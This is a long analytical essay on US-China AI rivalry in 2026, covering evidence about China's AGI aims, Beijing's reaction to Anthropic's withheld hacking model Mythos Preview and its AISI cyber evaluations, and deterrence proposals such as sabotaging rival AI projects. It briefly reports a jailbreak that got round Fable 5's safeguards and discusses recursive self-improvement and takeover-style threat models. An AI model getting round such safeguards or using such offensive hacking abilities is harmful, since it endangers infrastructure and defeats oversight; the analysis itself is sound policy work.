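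A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power within two or three years would probably take every chip it could get. China's refusal of the H200 is therefore fairly strong evidence that it isn't in a short race to AGI. It is weaker evidence against a long race, because leaders might accept slower progress on models now to avoid depending on an enemy later. The refusal may also have limited Chinese companies' access to computing power less than it seems, since RAND notes that they smuggle chips and build data centres abroad.

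### What company founders say

The heads of Chinese AI companies speak about AGI more directly than officials do. DeepSeek hopes to at least double the size of all its departments and become a "driving force" in AGI, and Z.ai plans to spend money from a share listing on the same goal, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a starting point and superintelligence as the ultimate goal.

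Some Chinese developers are also interested in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with Anthropic in this area. By November, Z.ai wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". After reviewing such statements, jacquesthibs had the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but do not yet take superintelligence seriously.

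Founders have reason to talk this way whatever their plans, because grand aims attract investors and researchers, and Z.ai was raising money. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist, said he wanted to build a long-term AGI organisation in China. But he was speaking at a company event that local authorities co-hosted, and he also suggested that China's advantage might be in small, efficient models for everyday tasks, according to NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China’s AGI Push*.

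A company's aim is also different from its government's. Remler argues that this distinction is little reassurance in China, because a 2017 law requires every organisation to support intelligence work and no company is politically able to refuse the party. If he is right, Beijing could acquire an AGI that it never planned by taking over what DeepSeek or Alibaba had built. This is a good reason to watch the companies, but Beijing's ability to take over a project is little evidence that Chinese leaders are now directing one.

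### Military procurement records

The Chinese army publishes many of its tenders, and its researchers publish papers and apply for patents. In *Artificial Eyes*, a study for Recorded Future, Haver (2025) used these records to examine how Chinese military intelligence uses generative AI. She concluded that the army and the defence industry had "likely procured" such systems to analyse public information and foreign technology. The army very likely adopted DeepSeek's models quickly in early 2025. Her evidence that the army used them for intelligence was a contractor's claim to have supplied a DeepSeek model.

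Some of the plans were ambitious. In December 2024 a state defence institute applied for a patent on a method for training a military model on reports from spies, intercepted signals, satellite images and other sources, so that the model could help at every stage of intelligence work. But a team that adapted Meta's Llama model in 2024 warned that language models invented too many facts to be used directly in intelligence work.

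Other studies found the same interest outside intelligence work. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found procurement documents showing the army adopting DeepSeek and similar systems. Reuters, in a review of hundreds of papers, patents and tenders, described a DeepSeek-powered vehicle from the state arms maker Norinco that can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour (carried in Taipei Times, 2025).

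These records show that the army wants AI, which few people doubt, but they are weak evidence that it wants AGI. An officer who buys a chatbot to summarise foreign news is using AI much as an office worker does. Inferring from such purchases that the army wants AGI is a leap similar to Team B's, which inferred Soviet aims from Soviet weapons. A tender shows only that someone wanted to buy a system, and a patent application shows only that someone had an idea. Haver warns that her sources do not necessarily represent official policy and that sellers have reason to exaggerate.

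The records can also be falsely reassuring, because the army would hardly advertise its most secret contracts. These researchers' use of Llama and DeepSeek suggests that they had no better secret model, but anyone working on one would probably not have told them.

In his CNAS assessment, Remler writes that AI could speed up military decisions enough to shift the balance in a war over Taiwan, and that Chinese models can already contribute meaningfully to offensive hacking. He admits that practical problems slow the Chinese army's adoption of civilian technology. Anthropic is more alarmed and thinks an army could field a model's new abilities in weeks. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues found in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* that many Chinese military decision-makers themselves expect major difficulties and new weaknesses enemies could exploit. Armies usually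 need time to test equipment and train people to use it, so weeks seems too fast for most weapons, though perhaps not for hacking tools, which are already software.

Remler thinks talk of a race distracts from these dangers. A Chinese model that can attack a power grid is a threat even if an American model could do it better. On this view, the US government can justify cyber defences without first deciding whether China wants AGI.

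### Thin evidence or a hidden effort

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, thinks Americans have largely imagined the race. His *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. He also fears that the belief in a race could become true, because an American sprint might persuade Beijing to start one. This is the security dilemma again, and Beijing has plenty of reason to worry. The Trump administration called its 2025 plan "Winning the AI Race", as *The Myth of the AI Race* in Foreign Affairs points out, and American companies openly say they are building AGI. Beijing therefore has better public evidence that America is racing than Washington has that China is.

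Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, describes how technology companies promoted the idea of a race in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk from AI in an essay opposing safety regulation. Claims deserve extra scrutiny when the people making them stand to gain, but they may still be true. The US Air Force gained from predicting that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles, and the Soviet Union did eventually build them.

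The opposing argument is that a secret effort would leave little trace in speeches, budgets or tenders. The Soviet Union hid its germ-weapons programme inside a civilian industry for more than fifteen years before Pasechnik defected. More recently, Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers, some working under false names, had completed a prototype of the Shenzhen chip machine early that year. So Beijing can hide a large technical project, though this one leaked within a year of the prototype's completion.

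Aims can also change faster than reports about them. RAND published its study in June 2025, and Chan testified in April 2026, nine days after Anthropic announced its withheld model, Mythos Preview. Chinese leaders may since have decided that frontier models matter more than they had thought. They could decide that in a week, but they would still need the chips, and a shortage would give other governments some time to notice the change.

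The public evidence favours Ó hÉigeartaigh's view of Chinese policy up to early 2026. It is a weaker guide to what Beijing would do if it came to believe AGI was close.

### What would tell the two apart

The table compares three observations by how likely each would be under the two explanations.

| Observation | If Beijing had a secret AGI project | If Beijing mainly wanted applications | Evidence by November 2026 |
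|---|---|---|---|
| One project takes a large share of China's best chips | Very likely | Unlikely | RAND described scattered, wasteful allocation in June 2025 |
| Leading researchers stop publishing | Likely | Possible, to protect trade secrets | In April 2026 Chan cited published Chinese research as a sign of real innovation; in May Anthropic thought companies were starting to keep their best models private |
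| Travel rules for researchers become stricter | Likely | Also likely, to stop leaks and recruitment by foreigners | Reported in May and September 2026 |

China has tightened its travel rules. In 2025 the authorities advised leading AI researchers and founders to avoid the United States. By May 2026 some people at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval for any foreign trip, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. In September the authorities extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports rely on anonymous sources. Also in September, China introduced exit bans for people it considers a danger to industrial or technological security, according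 to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

A government would impose rules like these around a secret project, and Beijing has long applied similar ones to nuclear scientists. But Chinese officials also feared losing more technology and people after Meta agreed to pay $2 billion for Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. American companies were offering top researchers very high salaries. The people affected by the rules still worked for competing companies, whereas a single national project would probably have brought many of them together.

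Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that China has a secret AGI project. She expects stricter travel rules with 90% probability if the project exists and 60% if it doesn't. The new rules should then raise her estimate to only about 14% (0.09 divided by 0.63). Her estimate also wouldn't change much if Chinese companies kept their best models private, since American companies do the same for commercial reasons, or if Beijing limited model exports.

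Evidence about chips could change her mind much more. Suppose a search had a 70% chance of finding a large, unexplained concentration of chips if the project existed, and a 5% chance of wrongly reporting one if it did not. Finding one would raise her estimate from 10% to about 61% (0.07 divided by 0.115), and finding none would lower it to about 3% (0.03 divided by 0.885). The search would be difficult because the chips could be in several places or in a data centre that also serves ordinary customers. But a large project would take chips away from companies that already complain of shortages, so analysts could look for unexplained cuts in those companies' supplies as well as for new buildings.

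## How Beijing read a withheld American model in 2026

Chinese officials could not download and test Claude Mythos Preview, as American officials can with many of the best Chinese models. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but kept it from the public because it was so good at hacking. Chinese officials had to judge it from what Anthropic and the British government chose to publish. By September China's minister of state security had named the model as a threat to the country's infrastructure, and in October Beijing proposed export controls on its own most advanced AI.

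### Eleven partners and a warning

Fortune reported in March, before the announcement, that Anthropic was testing the model, and shares in cybersecurity companies fell, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026).

Anthropic explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026) why it was limiting access to Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, perhaps including some who would not deploy them safely, and it wanted defenders to fix the flaws first. It gave the model to eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important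 software also got access. Anthropic added about 150 more in June and reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the first group had found over 10,000 serious flaws.

All eleven named partners are American. Anthropic also wrote that the model's abilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". It said it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive uses with American officials. A Chinese official could therefore find both a safety argument and a strategic one in the announcement.

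### Checking Anthropic's claims

Chinese experts could check some of Anthropic's claims themselves. The company described three flaws that software maintainers had already fixed, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. The code is public, so anyone could confirm that the flaws were real and old.

For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a document that does not reveal what the document says. Once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the string, and a match will show that the company had the document in April. But neither the examples nor the hashes show how often the model failed. Outsiders also had to rely on Anthropic's claim that the model had found nearly all the flaws without human help.

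UK AISI, which had access to the model, provided a more independent check in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that AISI later used to test Kimi K3. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It could not finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems. However, it got stuck on the simulation's ordinary computers, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment.

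In May, AISI reported that a newer version had finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six on the first simulation is weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still come out at least that far ahead by chance nearly one time in five. The result on the second simulation, Cooling Tower, is stronger evidence because no model had finished it before.

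AISI estimated in February that AI hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* (2026), Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well above that trend, but it was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

Beijing learned from these tests that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not tell whether the model could break into well-defended ones. Beijing also had no list of the flaws that Anthropic's partners had found but not yet fixed, some of which were probably in software that Chinese companies and ministries use.

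### Early Chinese commentary

The first Chinese reactions were calmer than the later official ones. *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated commentary published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes the mood as slightly grudging respect. Few commentators openly doubted Anthropic's claims, although some Chinese users call Claude "anti-China AI" because Anthropic supports export controls.

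A pseudonymous writer for the technology outlet GeekPark defended Anthropic's decision to withhold the model, arguing that a public warning would encourage people to fix their systems, while a release might cause a disaster. The writer added that nobody yet knew whether Anthropic had judged correctly.

Others thought limited access was good business. Founder Park, a GeekPark publication for entrepreneurs, joked that Anthropic could warn the world about evil hackers and then sell protection to companies that shared its values, since "collecting protection money makes money too". Cyber Zen Heart, a technology commentator, thought the safety concern was genuine but that Anthropic was also testing higher prices before going public. After the free credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

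Anthropic could have had both motives, and the commercial one doesn't make the flaws less real. Founder Park's more serious worry was that Chinese companies would fall behind if American companies stopped selling their best models, because the Chinese companies could no longer distil those models and would find it harder to learn how they worked. On this view, withholding a model hurts China even if nobody uses it to attack the country.

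### The American order of June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of a newer Mythos model with safeguards against hacking. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national, including its own employees, without a licence. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

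Three accounts of the letter differ. Reuters, which saw a copy, reported that Lutnick feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models (The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Bloomberg, which also saw a copy, reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions but cited laws on technology that an enemy's military intelligence could use (The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The accounts are compatible if Lutnick named military intelligence as his legal ground without offering evidence that any foreign service had used the models.

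Anthropic understood that the real reason was a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the method had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, also publicly cited the jailbreak as the reason, but said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it.

Albergotti (2026) reported a more alarming explanation in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. One unnamed person told him that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. He could not say which group it was, how it had got in or how the White House knew. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the order.

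The claim had changed by the time other outlets repeated it. Fortune (2026) attributed it to more than one unnamed source and said the group was suspected of using the jailbreak Amazon had discovered. Using a jailbreak on the public Fable 5 is much less serious than getting into the restricted Mythos. Fortune may have relied on an earlier version of Albergotti's article, which he updated, but a reader who saw both articles could easily count one source as several.

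The claim remains unconfirmed. American officials might have kept quiet to protect a secret source, but Anthropic would have needed to know about a break-in to investigate and stop it. If the suspicion was correct, someone in China may have known far more about Mythos than the public evidence shows, and Chinese officials' later fears may have been better informed than they seemed.

By early July Washington had lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards. Mythos was still available only to some "trusted" American organisations.

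### Official alarm, July to September

Reuters published the first detailed account of Beijing's reaction on 8 July, in a story The Straits Times ran as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Over the previous month, the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Officials also discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology a national security offence. They were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China.

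Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, said publicly that China needed its own Mythos. His company sells cybersecurity to the Chinese government, so he stood to gain from the alarm.

In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials saw models like Mythos as potential offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic would not let China use them for normal purposes. The officials were drawing up possible responses in case Washington punished Chinese developers, but were not preparing immediate action against American ones, according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*. Wu Xinbo, an expert on American affairs at Fudan University in Shanghai, said on the record that he had a different concern, that American AI companies could collect their customers' data and share it with the US government or military.

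On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model, in an article in the journal of China's internet regulator. He wrote that such systems were making it markedly easier to find software flaws and develop malware, and that this seriously endangered China's critical infrastructure. Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, points out that Chen gave no example of an attack. Chen listed six risks from AI and put the effect on political security first, ahead of hacking.

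| Claim | Month | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A China-linked group had accessed Mythos | June | One unnamed person, describing a suspicion |
| Beijing was discussing limits on foreign access to Chinese models | July | Three unnamed people |
| Officials feared that Washington might use Mythos against China | July | Two of those three |
| Officials saw Mythos as a potential offensive weapon | August | Unnamed people |
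| Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber endanger Chinese infrastructure | September | Chen's signed article |

Reuters and Bloomberg may have spoken to some of the same people, so their reports may not be independent. Chen's article makes the reported fear of American models that can hack more credible, but it does not confirm that officials expected Washington to attack. That claim still rests on unnamed sources.

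### A safety measure or a hidden weapon

The officials in these reports worried about what the model could do and who controlled it. None of them called Anthropic's safety argument a lie. Even a sincere announcement would not have reassured them, because a company can withhold a model for safety while its government uses it for espionage.

Anthropic's choice of partners made it more plausible to see the model as a weapon. Withholding a dangerous model from everyone protects everyone equally, but Anthropic gave American companies months to repair their systems while keeping its services closed to Chinese-controlled companies, as it had since 2025. China did benefit from some of the repairs, because Linux and FFmpeg are used worldwide and a fix protects any server where it is installed. But nobody in Project Glasswing was likely to repair software used only by Chinese companies and ministries.

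The June order probably strengthened the suspicion. If Washington thought Mythos would help Chinese military intelligence, Beijing had reason to think it would help American intelligence too. The order also showed that the US government could take control of access to a private company's model within hours.

But other evidence made Mythos an unlikely candidate for a planned American weapon in the summer of 2026. A government that wanted to surprise an enemy with a hacking weapon would not normally let the developer advertise what it could do, or let a foreign institute publish test results. Washington was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Officials had banned federal use of the company's technology, and Anthropic was challenging the ban in court. However, the ban could be lifted,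 and it did not apply to other developers' models.

### Whether the fear matched the tests

The test results gave solid grounds for the fear, because a model that finds flaws in every major operating system will find some that matter in China. The May result on Cooling Tower also made Chen's concern about infrastructure more reasonable than it would have been in April, since power stations and waterworks depend on industrial control systems.

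The cost of an attack would not have deterred a state. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, which at Anthropic's list price would cost between $2,500 if all were input and $12,500 if all were output. Three in ten attempts succeeded, so each success would cost at most about $8,000 to $42,000. That might be no cheaper than 20 hours of a human expert's time. The model's advantage to an attacker would be scale, because a government can run hundreds of copies at once but cannot quickly train hundreds of expert hackers.

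Chen's warning of serious risk went beyond what the tests showed, and he did not say how likely an attack was or how well China's defences would work. The most important systems are presumably better defended than those AISI simulated. The United States also had skilled human hackers long before Mythos, so Beijing needed to know how much the model added to their abilities, which no published test measured.

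By September Chinese officials also had a better way to study the danger than reading about Mythos. An American competitor had reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model was about as good as Mythos Preview at building attacks. If that was right, officials could run the model against their own networks and see what it broke. Anthropic had newer models by then, so the results would have understated the threat, but they would have shown which systems needed repair first.

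The fear therefore justified stronger defences. It would have been a poor reason to retaliate against Anthropic, and the August report suggests that Beijing saw this too.

### What Beijing had done by December

On 16 October, China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's export-control list. The draft would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

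For large models, the draft controls the trained weights and other core technology, such as source code and training methods. It applies if a model meets any one of three conditions, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance, safety or amount of use.

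No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the limit. But four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had more than 2 trillion parameters. Mixture-of-experts models can be very large and still need little computing power. For example, if a 2-trillion-parameter model uses 60 billion parameters for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens, it needs

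6 × (60 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about a ninth of the first threshold. The parameter count therefore covers models that the compute threshold would miss. The ranking condition is vaguer, because the draft does not specify whose rankings count.

The draft also covers the kind of ability Beijing feared in Mythos. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reports that the draft would ban the export of AI that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and require a licence for some AI tools that find software flaws. The Commerce Ministry said it wanted to stop non-state actors and other malicious users from attacking infrastructure, the defence industry and government systems. Anthropic had given much the same reason for withholding Mythos Preview.

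Fear of Mythos was probably only one cause. The same draft covers solar panels and gene therapies, and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) presented it as a routine update to stop core technologies from leaving the country. Beijing had also begun to keep AI companies at home for other reasons. In April it ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a deal they had agreed in December 2025, months before Mythos was known outside Anthropic.

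The proposal was much milder than the July report had suggested. Foreigners could still use the controlled models through apps and websites, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and open-source exports could qualify for automatic licences.

One measure took effect immediately. Until the new list is final, Chinese companies must register certain transfers of the 40 technologies with the ministry in advance. On 22 October an account linked to state media said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), so the ministry was still letting at least some companies share models abroad. Public consultation closed on 15 November, and on 3 December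 Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the new list as a proposal.

### Tighter control on both sides

The United States and China both tightened control over their models in 2026, but they did not become equally secretive. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported in November that American blocks on distillation and limits on the use of data centres abroad were delaying new Chinese models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5, much as Founder Park had feared. Meanwhile, Anthropic gave more people access to its hacking models, opening a programme in October with three levels of access for security professionals who could show they qualified.

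China's registration rule gives the Commerce Ministry, but not foreigners, more information about Chinese models. Chinese companies were still publishing weights in the autumn, so outsiders had lost little by December. They could lose more if the ministry starts to refuse licences for the largest models. Foreign governments would then have to test those models through a Chinese company's website, where the company could see their questions and filter the answers.

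## Proposals to assume the worst about rival AI

By 2026, American and Chinese officials were both guessing about AI models they could not test, and strategists had begun to propose rules for acting on those guesses. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) gives milder advice than its blunt title suggests. A more drastic proposal is for governments to threaten to sabotage a rival's most dangerous AI projects, but they could do this sensibly only if they knew what the rival was building.

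### Preparing for a crisis

Matan Chorev and Joel Predd begin with three foreign policy surprises. The September 11 attacks reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, the Arab revolutions drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope of stable relations with Moscow. In their view, officials could foresee many of the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those forces might take. They argue that AI could bring a bigger shock this decade, perhaps during the current presidential term.

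Chorev and Predd therefore ask leaders to assume that such a crisis could come soon, and to prepare now by working out the difficult choices and taking practical steps. The advice is meant for both optimists and sceptics about AI, and leaders can follow it without believing that China has a hidden model or is close to AGI. They say that nobody can know AI's path with certainty, and ask officials to debate strategies with "humility and caution".

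Their one claim about the rival is that leading American and Chinese companies are racing to achieve AGI. Chinese founders' statements give this some support. A hurried reader could take it to mean that the Chinese state is racing to achieve AGI, but the public evidence for that is much weaker.

Their examples also make the case for preparing look stronger than it is, because all three feared events happened. A fair test would include cases where people prepared for something that never came, such as the Soviet missile lead and Japan's Fifth Generation. Chorev and Predd expect some ideas that now seem unnecessary to look obvious in hindsight. Others will look as unnecessary as the weapons that Lyndon Johnson said America hadn't needed to build.

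### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang assume much more about how rivals will behave. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was head of Scale AI at the time. They expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, and that rivals would sabotage that state's attempt to build it rather than trust its promises. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and think it largely exists already.

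The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state instead attacks a rival's AI project before it succeeds. The main trigger is an "intelligence recursion", meaning recursive self-improvement without human researchers.

A state would escalate in steps. It would start by spying, then secretly sabotage training, then openly attack data centres or their power supply with cyberweapons, and finally bomb them. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain these steps to one another in advance, so that a small act of sabotage does not look like the start of a war. They also want developers to build data centres far from cities, and they hope that inspections will eventually supplement spying.

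The threat depends on visibility at every stage:

1. The watching state has to find the project.
2. It has to judge how far the project has got, including whether AI is helping the researchers or replacing them.
3. It has to act in time and then find out whether the sabotage worked.
4. The rival has to expect all this. If it thinks it can hide, the threat will not restrain it.
5. A rival that holds back has to be able to prove it. Otherwise it may suffer the sabotage anyway, and restraint gains it nothing.

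Saddam Hussein failed at the last step, after destroying weapons that he could not convince anyone were gone.

*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a Time article supporting the proposal, calls for more surveillance of rival AI programmes and stronger cyberattack capabilities. But even chips, the easiest part of a project to count, have proved hard to estimate, as the dispute over Wang's own figure for DeepSeek showed.

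If a state misses a real recursion, the rival may finish before anyone acts. The state could also mistake the training of an ordinary model for a recursion and sabotage the company doing it. That company then has good reason to retaliate, move its work somewhere less visible and protect it better, which makes the project look more suspicious and the next assessment less reliable.

Small error rates add up over repeated reviews. If a state reviews its rival every month and has a 2% chance each time of wrongly concluding that a recursion has begun, the chance of at least one false alarm over two years is 38% (1 − 0.98²⁴). If two states review each other this way, the chance of at least one false alarm between them is 62%.

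### The critics and the replies

The proposal drew criticism from the analysts Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, from David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and from a RAND group that included Iskander Rehman. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) summarised and answered their objections in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

| Objection | Critics | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China are only months apart, so neither is likely to gain a decisive lead | Wildeford and Delaney | Fully automated research could turn a lead of months into a decisive one |
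| A recursion could take days or weeks, leaving no time to respond | Abecassis | Most projections say months to years, and states can agree on earlier limits |
| Giving up a project costs about as much as losing it to sabotage, so the threat may not deter | Rehman and colleagues | The threat can still push the rival towards safer methods and make it spend money on protection |
| The victim may not know who attacked it, so deterrence will not work as it does with nuclear weapons | Wildeford and Delaney | Sabotage stops the project whoever carried it out |
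| Threatening sabotage is unilateral and coercive | Rehman and colleagues | Seeking total dominance is the coercive act, and sabotage is self-defence |

The reply on attribution works if the sabotaged training run was a real recursion, but not if it was targeted by mistake. A company that loses a harmless run without knowing who was responsible may blame the wrong country.

Other critics, including Jason Ross Arnold, worry that states cannot see each other's progress well and that a sudden advance may surprise them. The RAND group fears early attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both dangers but say they exist in any race for superintelligence. They argue that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and do not cooperate, and that agreed steps and inspections would make it less violent.

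*Superintelligence Strategy* is right that governments would misread one another even without Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). But a government that has publicly promised to sabotage a certain kind of project will feel more pressure to act on a doubtful report. The paper's claim that escalation is unavoidable without MAIM is also a worst-case estimate, since it leaves out the chance that governments will hesitate.

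Hendrycks and Khoja's weakest reply is that if a rival protects its data centres and refuses inspection despite warnings, other states would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". The rival might instead fear spies, criminals or the sabotage it has just been threatened with. Team B similarly inferred belligerence from Soviet bunkers. American strategists also recommend protecting American laboratories, and they do not treat this as proof that Washington is belligerent.

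Critics also complain that MAIM has no clear red lines, meaning limits that a rival knows it must not cross. Hendrycks and Khoja name the recursion as one, and argue that vague limits can work. For example, no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid, although nobody has said exactly how much damage would bring a nuclear response. But a blackout is obvious to everyone, while a research project can be hidden, so two governments could agree on the limit and still disagree about whether anyone had crossed it.

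In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give reasons why governments might not attack a rival's AI project. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not stop a project, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive attack would be most likely if a rival's intelligence explosion were plainly visible, so better visibility would not always make an attack less likely.

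### When a rival's investment is hidden

A government can rationally attack a harmless rival. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) model a state that can invest in military power and an adversary that can attack to prevent it. If the adversary can see any investment perfectly, peace holds because the state knows that investing would bring an attack, so it does not invest. If the adversary cannot, the state may try to finish investing in secret and shift the balance of power before the adversary can respond. The adversary knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence.

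A simplified version with illustrative numbers shows how this happens. Suppose a government would lose 100 if its rival finished a weapon, and 30 by attacking to prevent it. The rival would spend 10 to build the weapon, which would be worth 20 if it survived. The government cannot see whether the rival is building one.

Neither side can then settle on one fixed policy. If the rival always built, the government would always attack, so building would be pointless. If the rival never built, the government would never attack, and the rival could safely start. The stable result is for each side to be unpredictable, acting just often enough that the other gains nothing by changing course. If q is the chance that the rival builds and a is the chance that the government attacks, this happens when

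100q = 30, so q = 30%

20(1 − a) = 10, so a = 50%

The government attacks in half of cases, and 70% of those attacks hit a rival that has built nothing. It therefore attacks a harmless rival in 35% of cases, even though nobody has miscalculated.

Even modest intelligence can change this. Suppose the government has a 25% chance of catching the rival if it builds, never raises a false alarm, and attacks only when it catches something. Suppose too that the rival loses 30 if attacked. The rival's average payoff from building would then be 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 30 − 10 = −2.5. It is better off not building, and the government has no reason to attack.

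When a government loses less by attacking, a larger share of its attacks are mistakes. If it loses only 10, the rival builds just 10% of the time, but nine attacks in ten are mistakes. Debs and Monteiro likewise conclude that governments are more likely to launch preventive wars against states that are not arming when such wars are more effective. This is a problem for MAIM, whose supporters stress how easy it would be to sabotage a data centre. Cyberattacks are much cheaper than the invasion of Iraq, Debs and Monteiro's main example, so governments might use them on weaker evidence.

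Nuclear weapons matter in the model because if an attack could start a nuclear war, the expected loss from attacking may exceed the 100 that the government would lose by waiting. The government would then not attack even if it were certain that the rival was building, so the rival could build openly. For AI, the model suggests that visible investments, such as huge data centres, should be easier to deter than improved training methods, which leave few outward signs.

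A government can also respond with measures milder than an attack. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining power that does not know whether a rising one is friendly. A hostile rising power has reason to cooperate until it is stronger, so that others leave it alone. Limited containment makes this pretence less rewarding, so a power that still cooperates is more likely to be sincere. US chip controls on China might work this way, but only if China could expect them to loosen when it cooperated. If China thinks the United States will contain it whatever it does, it has little to gain by cooperating, and the United States can learn little about its intentions from whether it does.

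### Simulated races

No two states have raced to superintelligence, so researchers have asked people to act out such a race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of the tabletop exercise Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most groups had 8 to 12 players, divided into teams that represented large technology companies and governments, such as those of the United States and China.

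The teams were trying to reach "radically transformative AI", the most advanced level in the game. Each turn, every team chose up to two policy actions and divided its research effort among possible advances, without knowing what the others had chosen that turn. Teams could also keep their actions or research secret afterwards, in which case the facilitator worked out the results privately.

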